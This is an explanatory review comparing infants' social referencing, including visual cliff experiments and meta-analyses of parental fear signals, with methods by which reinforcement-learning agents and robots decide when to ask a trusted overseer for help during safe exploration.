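# Safe exploration guided by a trusted overseer's signals, compared with social referencing in infants

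## Social referencing and the problem of safe exploration

A crawling infant reaches an apparent drop covered by a sheet of clear plastic. It stops at the edge and looks at its mother, whose face may show alarm or encouragement. Developmental psychologists call the infant's response social referencing, which means using another person's reaction to an unfamiliar thing to decide how to act towards it. Engineers who build artificial agents that learn by trial and error face a similar problem, because some actions would leave an agent unable to try again. One proposal is that the agent should also stop and consult someone it has reason to trust.

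### What counts as social referencing

The referent is the object, person or situation that the reaction is about. *Social Referencing* (Walle, Reschke and Knothe, 2017) sets four conditions for the behavior. The situation must matter emotionally to the person referencing, and that person must actively seek information, understand what the other person's expression means, and respond differently as a result.

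These conditions rule out some similar behaviours. When one newborn's crying sets off a whole nursery, that is emotional contagion, because the other babies have learned nothing about any object. Conditioning is harder to rule out, since researchers have trained a small sample of 5-month-olds to produce behaviour that resembles social referencing. Walle and colleagues accept that the training worked but deny that it is the same process, because infants in other studies seem to understand what an expression is about. They also exclude plain instruction, such as a mentor showing an apprentice how to weave a basket, because it passes on information but no emotional evaluation. It would count as social referencing if the apprentice held up the basket and looked to the mentor for an evaluation of it.

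Aktar, Mandell and colleagues (2015), in *Infants' Temperament and Mothers', and Fathers' Depression Predict Infants' Attention to Objects*, divide social referencing into three components: the infant attends to the adult's emotional signal, links the signal to its referent, and uses it to regulate its own behaviour. An infant can succeed at one component and fail at the next. For example, it may see that its father is frightened but think he is afraid of the dog when he is afraid of the stove.

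Psychologists disagree about when social referencing begins. Aktar and colleagues put the onset between 10 and 14 months, while Ehli, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*, put it between 7 and 10. Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick (2012), in *The Role of Intersensory Redundancy in the Emergence of Social Referencing*, consider the evidence reliable from about 10 months but report an effect at 5½ months. They showed 32 infants films of an actress who reacted happily to one moving toy and fearfully to another. Half the infants watched with sound and half without. When the experimenters switched which toy went with which emotion, only the infants who had heard the voice looked longer, and the same infants later preferred to touch the toy from the happy film.

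That experiment was small, with 16 infants in each condition, and it exposed them for minutes where other studies give 20 or 30 seconds. It is also doubtful that it meets the standard of Walle and colleagues, because the films showed the actress's reaction without the infants having to seek it. Much of the disagreement about ages arises because studies measure different components. Six-month-olds already look towards their parents during a puzzling event, according to *Social looking, social referencing and humor perception in 6-and 12-month-old infants*, which also notes that most experiments overlook younger infants because they need participants who can move about. Acting on an adult's reaction comes later. In a 1988 study that Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick review, infants held back from a toy after an adult's fearful expression at 10 to 22 months but not at 6 to 9. *Emotional Movement Kinematics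 Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* recounts that 12-month-olds avoided an object after a televised actor reacted badly to it, but 10-month-olds did not. Most researchers would accept twelve months as the age at which infants show the whole sequence.

Researchers agree less on why infants look up at all. On one account, the infant wants information about whatever it has encountered. On the other, it is upset and wants comfort, and any information it picks up is a by-product. Ehli and colleagues find evidence for both. In most studies infants look more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their mother, which is hard to explain if they want comfort. But in the few experiments that varied the danger, infants looked more when the threat was greater and the situation less ambiguous, which fits the comfort account better. Ehli and colleagues suspect that the function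 shifts with the level of threat. The dispute matters for any comparison with machines because a software agent requests help to get information and has no distress to soothe.

### Learning by trial and error

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard terms. At each moment, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent did. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In a gridworld, a small test environment made of cells, the state might be the cell the agent occupies, the actions the four directions, and the reward 1 for reaching a goal cell and 0 otherwise.

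The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward from its starting state s₀:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last time step, and E is an average over the possible random outcomes. If the agent knew in advance where each action led and what reward it gave, it could calculate what to do. It usually does not know this, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which means passing up actions that it already knows to be decent.

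A common way to make an agent explore is to have it treat untested actions as good until experience shows otherwise. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this optimism relies on the assumption that later gains can offset early mistakes. That is true in a video game, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. This literature calls such a mistake an irreversible error or a catastrophe. Safe exploration means learning about an environment without causing unacceptable harm.

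### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a choice between two actions, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell from the starting state which is which, and it cannot undo its choice.

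Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent lives for T steps. With nothing to go on, the agent picks the left-hand action with some probability p. Compared with an agent that knew where Heaven was, it loses (1 − p)T on average if Heaven lies to the left and pT if Heaven lies to the right. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is T/2 or more. The shortfall against a comparison policy is called regret, and learning theorists generally ask that regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the average loss stays at 1/2 or more in the worse case. If a door connected the two places, an agent that landed in Hell could find that it gives no reward and walk through to Heaven, losing only one step's reward however large T is. The rewards are the same in both versions, but without the door the agent cannot act on what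 it has learned.

Refusing to try anything new does not help either, since the untried action may be the one that leads to Heaven. Any method that guarantees good results needs something extra, and most of the field assumes a way out of Hell. Some algorithms assume periodic resets to the start, and others assume that every state can be reached from every other. A less obvious approach compares the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell counts as successful by that standard, because all actions there are equally good.

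*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to approach the best performance still available from their current position. Such an agent can never quite rule out that some neglected course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. As a result, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried, which for a capable agent in the real world would be a severe loss of ability. The proof assumes that no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever, which seems a mild assumption. More importantly, the theorem applies only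 to agents with this very ambitious guarantee. An agent with a weaker guarantee can avoid the result, and the paper presents one that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor does.

Prior knowledge offers another way to explore safely. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a cost as well as a reward and requires expected total cost to stay below a budget in every episode of learning. The agent may perform badly while it learns, as long as it stays safe. It starts with a cautious policy obtained from recorded data or a simulator. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. The paper proves that this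 keeps the agent within budget with high probability, and reports tests in simulation and on physical hardware. However, all the guidance has to be given before exploration begins, and the proof holds only if the cautious policy is safe and the true environment is among those the agent considered possible from the outset.

An agent with neither a way out nor a safe policy could abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut studies this option in a setting where the reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the reward for abstaining is always 0. Such caution can prevent disaster, but if every situation the agent meets is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to learn where acting would be rewarded, and low regret is impossible.

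The remaining option is to ask someone. If the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem can ask one question of a person who knows which door is which, its regret is zero.

### What an overseer can provide

An overseer is the trusted person or system whose signals an agent consults or obeys. Overseers can help in several ways, which differ in who starts the exchange and when the help arrives. These differences matter a great deal if the agent could make an irreversible mistake.

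In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent starts the exchange. At any step it may query the overseer (in this literature, the mentor) before acting, and the overseer demonstrates the action they would take in that state. The agent learns what to do without having to try the alternatives, but it does not learn why, or how bad the alternatives were. It also gets no help in a dangerous situation that it fails to recognise as dangerous.

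Intervention covers that gap because the overseer blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect, whether or not the agent had any doubts. However, the overseer must pay constant attention. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) judge the human labour prohibitive for complex real-world tasks, and propose reducing it by having robots ask people more questions and explain themselves.

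Evaluative feedback grades an action as good or bad without indicating what to do instead. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, distinguishes it from corrective feedback, which does supply the alternative. Both usually come after the action. That timing works for teaching a robot to stack cups, but it is too late to prevent a first step off a ledge. To prevent that step, the overseer must grade it before it is taken or have already graded one that is similar enough.

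The last kind of signal is affective, an emotional expression in face, voice or posture, which is what the infant gets from its mother. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes systems that watch a trainer's face through a camera and convert expressions into rewards, for instance 1 for a happy face and 0 or −1 for a sad one. These systems are attractive because the trainer needs no training. The survey lists two drawbacks, that a face alone does not reliably identify an emotion and that the conversion may lag behind events. The infant also takes its mother's alarm to be about the drop, whereas a reward of −1 counts against whatever the agent has just done.

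These forms mix freely in practice, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places facial expressions, action advice, corrections and queries in one classification. Some are closer to social referencing than others. By the basket-weaving test, a mentor who demonstrates the right action is giving instruction. The best-developed theory of asking for help therefore concerns instruction, which Walle and colleagues explicitly exclude from social referencing. Evaluative feedback that the agent has requested comes closer.

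### From the infant's glance to an agent's procedure

To use an overseer's signals in unfamiliar situations as an infant uses an adult's at a drop, an agent would have to complete five steps. First, it must notice that the situation is unfamiliar, or it won't ask for guidance. Plaut and colleagues have the agent measure how far its current state is from those it has experienced, and trust its own knowledge less as that distance grows. Second, it must read the overseer's signal, which includes working out what the signal is about. Third, it must decide how much weight to give the signal, because the overseer may be mistaken, have a poor view or know less than the agent. It must then act, by going ahead, staying away or finding another route. Finally, it must remember the answer so that it doesn't have to ask again. Infants can do this to some extent. Walle and colleagues cite an experiment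 in which 14-month-olds retained an adult's emotional message about a toy for an hour, and 11-month-olds for three minutes.

Reading and acting together cover the three components that psychologists distinguish. Noticing comes before them and remembering comes after. Weighing comes between reading and acting, when an infant may understand a signal but not be persuaded by it.

The comparison is an analogy that could hold at one step and fail at the next, and none of this shows that infants and agents solve the problem in the same way. Most of the AI research did not grow out of the infant research. Plaut and colleagues motivate the idea of a mentor with the examples of a doctor who supervises AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. Gu and colleagues write that people could guard robots as parents safeguard infants, and that newborns put harmful objects in their mouths, but they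 cite no infant study in either place. The Parenting algorithm takes its name from child-rearing.

The few AI papers that build directly on developmental psychology mostly study neighbouring topics. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) places a simulated infant with a simulated caregiver and finds that the infant learns to predict difficult events better when the caregiver responds closely to what it does. The caregiver follows a fixed script and does not warn of danger. *The SocialAI School* (2023) is closer to social referencing because its agents must use a companion's pointing or words as a cue. They mastered their training environments but failed to transfer the skill to new ones, the kind of situation in which infants look to a caregiver.

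## How strongly a caregiver's signal changes what infants do

An artificial agent modeled on infants would inherit the strength or weakness of their response to a caregiver, so the size of that response matters. The best-known measurement comes from the visual cliff, a table with a glass top over an apparent drop, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built to study depth perception. Sorce, Emde and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, used it to test whether a mother's facial expression alone could determine if her infant crossed.

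### Mothers' faces on the visual cliff

The infants were 12 months old and could crawl. According to *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008), the experimenters chose a 30 cm drop under the glass because infants in pilot work had paused at that edge and looked towards their mothers. Each mother stood at the far side of the glass and held one expression, without speaking or gesturing. Within the two-minute trial, 74% of infants crossed when their mother looked joyful, 73% when she looked interested, 11% when she looked angry, and none when she looked fearful.

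The groups were small. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023), a review that pools this experiment with later ones, lists 61 infants at the start of the comparison between joy and fear and 36 at the end. Seventeen of the 36 saw the fearful face, and none of them crossed. Of the remaining 19, who saw the joyful face, 14 crossed. This difference is far too large to put down to chance, but it does not show that a fearful face always stops an infant. If one infant in six would cross despite a fearful face, a group of 17 would still contain no crossers about one time in twenty.

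A control experiment removed the apparent danger from the visual cliff. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues give the depth of the drop as 0 cm, while *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a University of Washington teaching page by I-LABS, gives it as a few centimetres. Nearly 75% of these infants never looked at their mothers, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) note that an adult's expression generally has little or no effect when infants can easily judge the object for themselves. They take this as evidence that infants do not simply become afraid because the adult is, since that fear should stop them on a flat surface too. The argument is reasonable, but the cliff evidence for it comes only from the few infants who looked at their mothers.

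Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, think the main experiment shows less than its fame suggests. About 40% of the infants in each condition dropped out, perhaps because a mother's frozen face upset them. These dropouts, roughly 11 infants in the fear group and 13 in the joy group, are unlikely to explain the result by themselves. Even if all 11 would have crossed and all 13 would have refused, the joy group would still have crossed slightly more often, at about 44% against 39%.

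The height of the drop is a more serious problem. Sorce and colleagues wanted an ambiguous drop, but according to Karasik and colleagues, the highest drop a 12-month-old crawler can manage is between 6 and 23 cm, depending on the infant, and infants of this age avoid a real drop of 30 cm. Walk, in *Two types of depth discrimination by the human infant*, found something similar with the glass in place. Most infants would cross a visual drop of 5 inches (13 cm) to reach a calling mother, but few of those older than 10 months would cross one of 10 inches (25 cm).

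Attempts to repeat the result support the same conclusion. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Bradshaw, Goldsmith and Campos in which 63% of 12-month-old crawlers avoided crossing a 25.7 cm drop even though their mothers wore positive expressions. In a 2004 experiment by Vaish and Striano, infants whose mothers looked positive took an average of 215 seconds to cross. Sorce and colleagues stopped their trials at 120 seconds and would have scored a crossing that slow as a refusal.

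If most infants of this age keep off such a drop anyway, it is not surprising that none crossed towards a frightened mother. It is more surprising that three-quarters crossed towards a happy one. The cliff experiment may therefore be better evidence about encouragement than about warning, but other laboratories have had trouble getting infants to cross towards a happy mother, and the effect of encouragement failed to replicate.

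The glass looks dangerous but feels solid. Infants soon learn that it will hold them, so experimenters can test each infant only once. The glass also lets infants make mistakes without falling. Of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face, 11 went over the edge and then came back. Sorce and colleagues counted these infants as avoiding the drop, but Karasik and colleagues point out that without the glass, they would have fallen as soon as they put their hands over the edge. By that stricter standard, 6 of the 17 infants avoided the drop.

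Karasik and colleagues add that most infants did not look at their mothers before crossing. This fits the count of 11 if many infants looked up only once they were on the glass, then turned back when they saw their mother's face. For safe exploration, that would be too late, since the warning would come after the step it was meant to prevent. This is one reason Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph moved to real slopes and drop-offs, where an experimenter catches the infants who misjudge.

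### The average effect across studies

Most experiments other than the cliff use a strange toy or a stranger. *Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway* (Aktar and Bögels, 2017) describes one in which de Rosnay and colleagues trained mothers without anxiety disorders to behave anxiously. A stranger talked with the mother while her infant watched, and the researchers then measured how much the infant feared and tried to avoid the stranger.

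Nimphy and colleagues found 23 studies in which infants up to 30 months old saw a parent react fearfully to something new. Experimenters controlled how parents behaved in 19 and observed parents' natural reactions in the other four. The reviewers scored fear (crying or a frightened face) separately from avoidance (turning or moving away). Nineteen of the 23 studies reported enough data to pool.

The reviewers express the result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a small correction for sample size. For infants' fear, g was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.64), and for avoidance it was 0.46 (0.26 to 0.65). In the experiments alone, g was 0.44 for both, which matters because observational studies cannot separate the effect of a parent's expression from that of the genes parent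 and child share.

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.46 means that an infant who has seen a parent react with fear will be more avoidant than one who has seen a parent react neutrally or happily in about 63 of 100 such pairs. The confidence interval runs from about 57 to 68, and the figure would be 50 if the parent's reaction had no effect. The cliff experiment, the most famous result in the field, found a much larger effect than is typical, about 87 in 100 if pairs of infants who behaved alike count as half.

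Even the typical figure needs some care, because it mostly compares fear with cheerfulness. In 21 of the 23 studies, the control group saw only positive expressions, and the other two studies had both a positive and a neutral group. Some of the effect could therefore come from smiles that drew infants towards the toy. The pooled figure does not isolate how much a warning changes infants' behaviour compared with no signal, which someone designing a warning signal would want to know.

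The results also vary between studies. Nimphy and colleagues report Q, a statistic that measures how far results scatter around their average. It was 76.5 for fear, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone, and 52.5 for avoidance, compared with about 18. By the usual formula, roughly 79% of the variation in the fear results and 66% in the avoidance results reflects real differences between studies. A caregiver's fear seems to matter a good deal in some set-ups and hardly at all in others.

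Only six of the 17 studies that measured fear found an effect, as did 11 of the 21 that measured avoidance. An experiment with 20 infants in each group would detect an effect of 0.46 only about three times in ten, and several of the studies were about that size or smaller. If the effect is real but modest, samples this small should produce many null results. The reviewers also checked whether unpublished null results inflate the average and found no sign that they do. Where a paper reported only that a result was not significant, the reviewers entered an effect of zero, which if anything lowers the average.

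It is less clear which infants respond most. One study found an effect only in girls. Another found it at 13 to 23 months but not in younger or older children. On a visual cliff where parents behaved naturally, Möller and colleagues found that fathers' anxious signals were associated with more fear and avoidance in infants, but mothers' were not. A different study found that mothers' expressions predicted fear at one year and fathers' did not. These contradictory results are probably mostly noise. Temperament looked more promising as a predictor, since infants with a fearful, inhibited style avoided things more after a parent showed fear, but that pattern was no longer significant when Nimphy and colleagues excluded studies in which parents behaved naturally.

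The finding that discouragement works better than encouragement has held up fairly well. Fang and Xiao, in *Emotional Consensus Matters* (2025), showed 39 toddlers videos in which four women spoke sadly about one new object and four others spoke neutrally about another. When the two objects then appeared side by side, the toddlers looked first at the neutral one in 59% of trials. Happy videos produced no preference in either direction. In a second experiment with 35 toddlers, the women disagreed about the object, and the aversion disappeared.

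These effects are small, and the difference in total looking time after the sad videos fell just short of significance. Effects on looking also don't always extend to action. In *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, emotion conveyed through movement affected what 12-month-olds looked at but not what they touched. Still, an agent that gave more weight to warnings than to encouragement would err in the safer direction wherever mistakes are irreversible, though it would miss some harmless opportunities.

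The evidence supports a real, moderate effect after a single exposure, mostly in Western, educated families and with harmless objects. An infant who ignored its mother's alarm about a toy robot may have understood her but judged, correctly, that the robot was safe. The pooled figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often infants would heed a warning about real danger, but it does rule out the idea that infants automatically follow a caregiver's expression.

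### Information or comfort

How a caregiver's signal can affect infants also depends on whether they look to the caregiver for information or for comfort. Ehli and colleagues set out what each explanation predicts for more and less familiar adults and for more and less threatening situations.

| | Information account | Comfort account | Findings under 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom infants look at more | The less familiar adult | The more familiar adult | Mostly the less familiar adult |
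| Whose reaction guides exploration | The less familiar adult's | The more familiar adult's | Mixed |
| Looking as threat rises | Falls | Rises | Rises, in few studies |
| Exploration as threat rises | Falls | Falls | Falls, in few studies |
| Distress as threat rises | No change | Rises | Rises, in few studies |

The information account's first prediction is that infants look more at a stranger than at their mother, even though she is usually the person they trust most. Its supporters argue that infants prefer novelty and may need longer to read an unfamiliar face. They add that the stranger is usually the experimenter, who visibly knows more about the laboratory and its toys. The prediction about threat rests on the idea that obvious danger leaves infants less to find out. On the comfort account, danger raises infants' arousal, which they cannot yet calm alone, so they turn to whoever has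 calmed them before.

Infants' preference for looking at strangers is the best support for the information account, but Ehli and colleagues object that an infant who wants comfort from its mother can move closer to her instead of looking. One study found that infants looked at their mothers less when they were closer to them. In many experiments the mother sat nearby, so infants could have been getting comfort from her without looking. A recent experiment makes this more plausible. In *It's Safe to Look*, Addabbo, Guida and colleagues (2025) showed 48 seven-month-old infants happy, neutral and fearful faces on a screen while half of the mothers kept a hand on the infant's lap. The touch affected the infants' attention to fearful faces. The task was not social referencing, because infants had no object to judge, but it suggests that contact alone can change how infants deal with signs of threat.

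It is also unclear whether infants look at strangers because they are strangers or because they are experts. When researchers kept familiarity constant, infants preferred the adult with more expertise. One team then tested some infants at home, where the parent should be the expert, but they still looked more at the experimenter. This result does not settle the question, because infants could have seen the experimenter instructing the parent.

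Bazhydai and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by making both adults strangers. Thirty 12-month-olds met one adult who reliably named objects and another who was just as sociable but did not know the names. The experimenters then asked each infant to find one of two new objects by an unfamiliar name, so the infant could only guess. In this phase, but not in others, the infants turned to the knowledgeable adult more than to the ignorant one. Comfort cannot easily explain this, because both adults were unfamiliar and friendly. The study shows that infants of this age can look to adults for information, but because the task involved words and not danger, it leaves open whether they do so at the edge of a drop.

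Infants' behavior after looking is less consistent. In one study that Ehli and colleagues review, infants explored more with an unfamiliar experimenter than with their mother. In another, they approached the strange object only after their parent had told them about it. In a third, they looked longer at a toy when the mother provided the information but played with it more when the experimenter did. Contrary to the comfort account's prediction, infants were no less distressed when the adult was more familiar, but most were barely distressed to begin with.

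The limited evidence on threat favours the comfort account. In one experiment, infants looked at adults more after a toy dog barked than before. Ehli and colleagues count the bark as an increase in threat, but it might equally have puzzled the infants, in which case the information account would also predict more looking. Most infants did not look up on the shallow visual cliff, but this doesn't favour either account, because a flat surface is neither threatening nor puzzling.

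Ehli and colleagues suggest testing familiarity and threat together. If infants' motive for looking shifts from information to comfort as the threat grows, their preference for strangers should fade. A later study, *If looks could talk* (2024), examined both factors and concluded that each influences whom infants interact with and how. A single motive is therefore less likely to explain every look, and a mixture of seeking information and seeking comfort seems the best guess at present.

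### What an agent would inherit

An agent built on the information account would ask for help when it could not tell what an action would do. It would ask the overseer most likely to know, even one it had never dealt with, and treat the answer as evidence about the object in front of it. Plaut and colleagues' agents time their requests in a similar way, asking a mentor for help in states unlike those they have seen, but they have only one mentor.

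The nearest software equivalent of comfort-seeking would be a general level of caution that rises with danger and falls when a trusted overseer appears calm. This would be risky because the overseer's calm would lower the agent's caution towards everything. An overseer who was calm about one object could make the agent bolder towards another the overseer had not seen.

But the comfort account also predicts that infants check more when more is at stake, a behavior worth copying. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of picking the worse of two toys, which would lose it 1 point, and a 1% chance of misjudging a ledge, which would lose it 1,000 points. The expected losses are 0.4 and 10 points. If a query deducts 1 point and always yields the right answer, the agent should ask about the ledge and not about the toys, even though it is far more certain about the ledge. An agent that asked only when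 it was most uncertain would ask about the toys instead.

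## Recognising that a situation is unfamiliar

An agent benefits from an overseer only if it sometimes asks for help, but asking before every action would leave every decision to the overseer. To ask only when it helps, the agent must first estimate how likely its own choice is to be wrong. The agent at the ledge estimated a 1% chance of error. If it had estimated 0.05%, its expected loss would have been half a point, less than the penalty for asking, and it would have stepped forward without a query.

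An agent that asks the overseer for help at a random one in five steps will avoid only about one in five of its mistakes. To do better, it needs a measure of its own ignorance that is higher where it makes more mistakes.

### Infants who could ask for help

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, looked for such an estimate in 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes and drew a curtain across them for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. The infant then pointed to a box and got the toy if the choice was right. On some trials the experimenter drew the curtain before hiding the toy, so the infant could only guess. Half the infants had learned in two practice trials that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The other half had not learned this, and their parents did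 not help.

Infants who could ask for help pointed to the correct box 66% of the time and the others 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages leave out the trials on which infants asked. Infants who could ask gave fewer wrong answers than the other group and about the same number of right ones, which suggests that they asked mainly when they would otherwise have been wrong. Asking at random would have reduced both right and wrong answers, and if playing with a parent had made the infants keener, they would have given more right answers. Infants also asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen where the toy went.

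The unchanged number of right answers is slightly puzzling. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still guess correctly half the time, so infants who asked for help whenever they had forgotten should have given fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Right answers did fall on the trials where the infants could not have known where the toy was. On the other trials, the drop may have been too small to detect with groups of about 40.

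Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask never did. They were right 56% of the time, no better than the untaught group, while those who asked were right 72% of the time. The infants who asked may have understood the game better, since they tended to know more words. In the untaught group, 15 infants sometimes turned to their parents anyway, but no more often on harder trials. This counts against the comfort account, on which a stuck infant should look to its parent without training, although the parents' lack of response may have discouraged these infants. It also suggests that a sense of not knowing does not lead infants to ask until they have learned that asking works.

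Other evidence suggests that infants sense they don't know something before they begin asking for help. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, from the same group, reports that infants as young as 12 months estimate their confidence in a decision and monitor their own errors. *12- and 24-Month-Old Infants’ Search Behavior Under Informational Uncertainty* reports that infants took longer to start searching for a hidden toy as their information got worse, but notes that they may only have been trying to remember. Children say "I don't know" later, at about three years according to *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, and then only if adults ask in the right way.

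The infants in Goupil and colleagues' study understood the game but had forgotten one fact in it. An infant at the visual cliff is ignorant in a different way, because it has never encountered such a surface. An agent can be ignorant in either way, and engineers' methods for detecting ignorance differ in which kind they detect.

### Visit counts and disagreement between models

In the simplest approach, the agent counts its visits to each state and asks the overseer whenever the count is too low. In a gridworld of 100 cells, an agent that asks on its first three visits to each cell will ask at most 300 times.

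Counting fails once states become detailed. A camera image 64 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, contains 12,288 numbers, and a robot will almost never receive the same image twice. The count for the current image is therefore almost always zero, and the robot keeps asking for guidance. One remedy is to measure how close the current state is to earlier ones, as Plaut and colleagues' agents do. The Parenting algorithm uses its own familiarity rule. But someone has to choose the measure of closeness. By most measures of image difference, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the same counter are nearly the same situation, although only one of them is safe in a microwave.

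Another approach is to train several models on different random samples of the same data and see whether they agree. The models learn much the same behaviour where data are plentiful, but may disagree where there are none, because nothing in their training constrains them to give the same answer. Suppose five models propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.4. If they propose −20, 0, 5, 10 and 30 degrees, the variance is 260, and the agent should ask the overseer.

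This method detects unfamiliarity without anyone having to define it, but it takes several times as much computing, and the models can all make the same mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried a version that gave one language model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. For some questions, the model never chose the correct option.

### Novelty combined with the risk of failure

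A robot may need help even with a familiar task. It may have brought a spoon to someone's mouth hundreds of times, but the movement still leaves little room for error. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) therefore had a robot ask for help if the actions proposed by a group of models differed too much, or if its estimated risk of failure was too high. The robot learned by imitating a person, who took over when it asked and whose corrections became new training data.

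To estimate risk, the robot learns a function Q(s, a), which is roughly its probability of eventually completing the task if it takes action a in state s, with later successes counting for less. The risk is 1 − Q(s, a). If a ring is wedged against the side of the peg it should slide over, the situation may look familiar, but the robot has rarely succeeded from there, so Q is low and the robot asks for help.

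In simulation, a robot trained in this way picked up a ring and threaded it over a peg in 73 of 100 attempts without help. When Hoque and colleagues removed either trigger from training, it succeeded in 49. With a person available during the test, the full system succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 when it used only the novelty trigger and 12 when it used only the risk trigger. With so few attempts, the full system's true success rate could still be as low as 86%.

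The robots also completed more tasks when the system decided when to ask for help than when human supervisors decided when to step in. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. When the robots asked for help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, even though the supervisors played a card game between requests. When the supervisors had no card game and watched constantly to decide when to step in, the robots completed 5.1.

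Hoque and colleagues set both thresholds according to how often the supervisor was willing to help. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. This is convenient for the supervisor, but it means the robot decides whether to ask based on the supervisor's time rather than the harm a mistake would do. In a workshop where 10% of states were dangerous, a robot with this budget would initially treat most of the dangerous states as acceptable.

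Later work has criticised this design. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that such thresholds work only as well as the estimates of novelty and risk they depend on. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, found that ThriftyDAgger often interrupted attempts that were going well. Their own system tracks the robot's progress instead of its uncertainty. A separate model, already trained on many tasks, estimates from the camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if that estimate drops sharply or stops rising.

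At its best setting, this trigger distinguished failing attempts from successful ones with at least 96% accuracy in four simulated tasks. Li and colleagues then used it to train real robots. After two rounds of corrections, the robots succeeded in 64% of 80 attempts across four tasks, compared with 53% for robots trained with ThriftyDAgger and 49% at the start. The 11-point gap between the two methods could be due to chance in samples of that size.

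For safe exploration, the timing of the trigger matters more. On two simulated tasks that Li and colleagues had not used to tune it, the trigger fired on failing attempts an average of 35% and 41% of the way through the time allowed. They acknowledge that it reacts only once there is evidence of failure, which limits its use where failures are hard to undo.

### Calibrating the decision to ask

All these triggers need a threshold, and an engineer can't tell from a raw score where to set it. Ren and colleagues addressed this in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. The system then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that selects a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

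The engineers set the threshold using example cases, 400 in these experiments, in which they have labelled the correct step. Suppose they will accept failure in 15% of cases. In the basic version of the method, they set the threshold at the highest score that 341 of the 400 correct steps reach, slightly more than 85% of them. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks for help.

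Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The language model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to a third option. The two bowls score above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means.

Now suppose the model gives 0.90 to the metal bowl, 0.07 to the plastic one and 0.03 to the third option. Only the metal bowl passes, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The instruction is as ambiguous as before, but the robot misses the ambiguity because the model is overconfident.

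Calibration can correct for overconfidence if the example cases show the same overconfidence. If correct steps had often scored as low as 0.07 in those cases, the threshold would have been 0.07 or lower, both bowls would have passed, and the robot would have asked for help. Ren and colleagues saw this kind of correction when they switched to GPT-3.5, an older language model with a strong bias towards options labelled D and E. KnowNo still chose correctly as often as required, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

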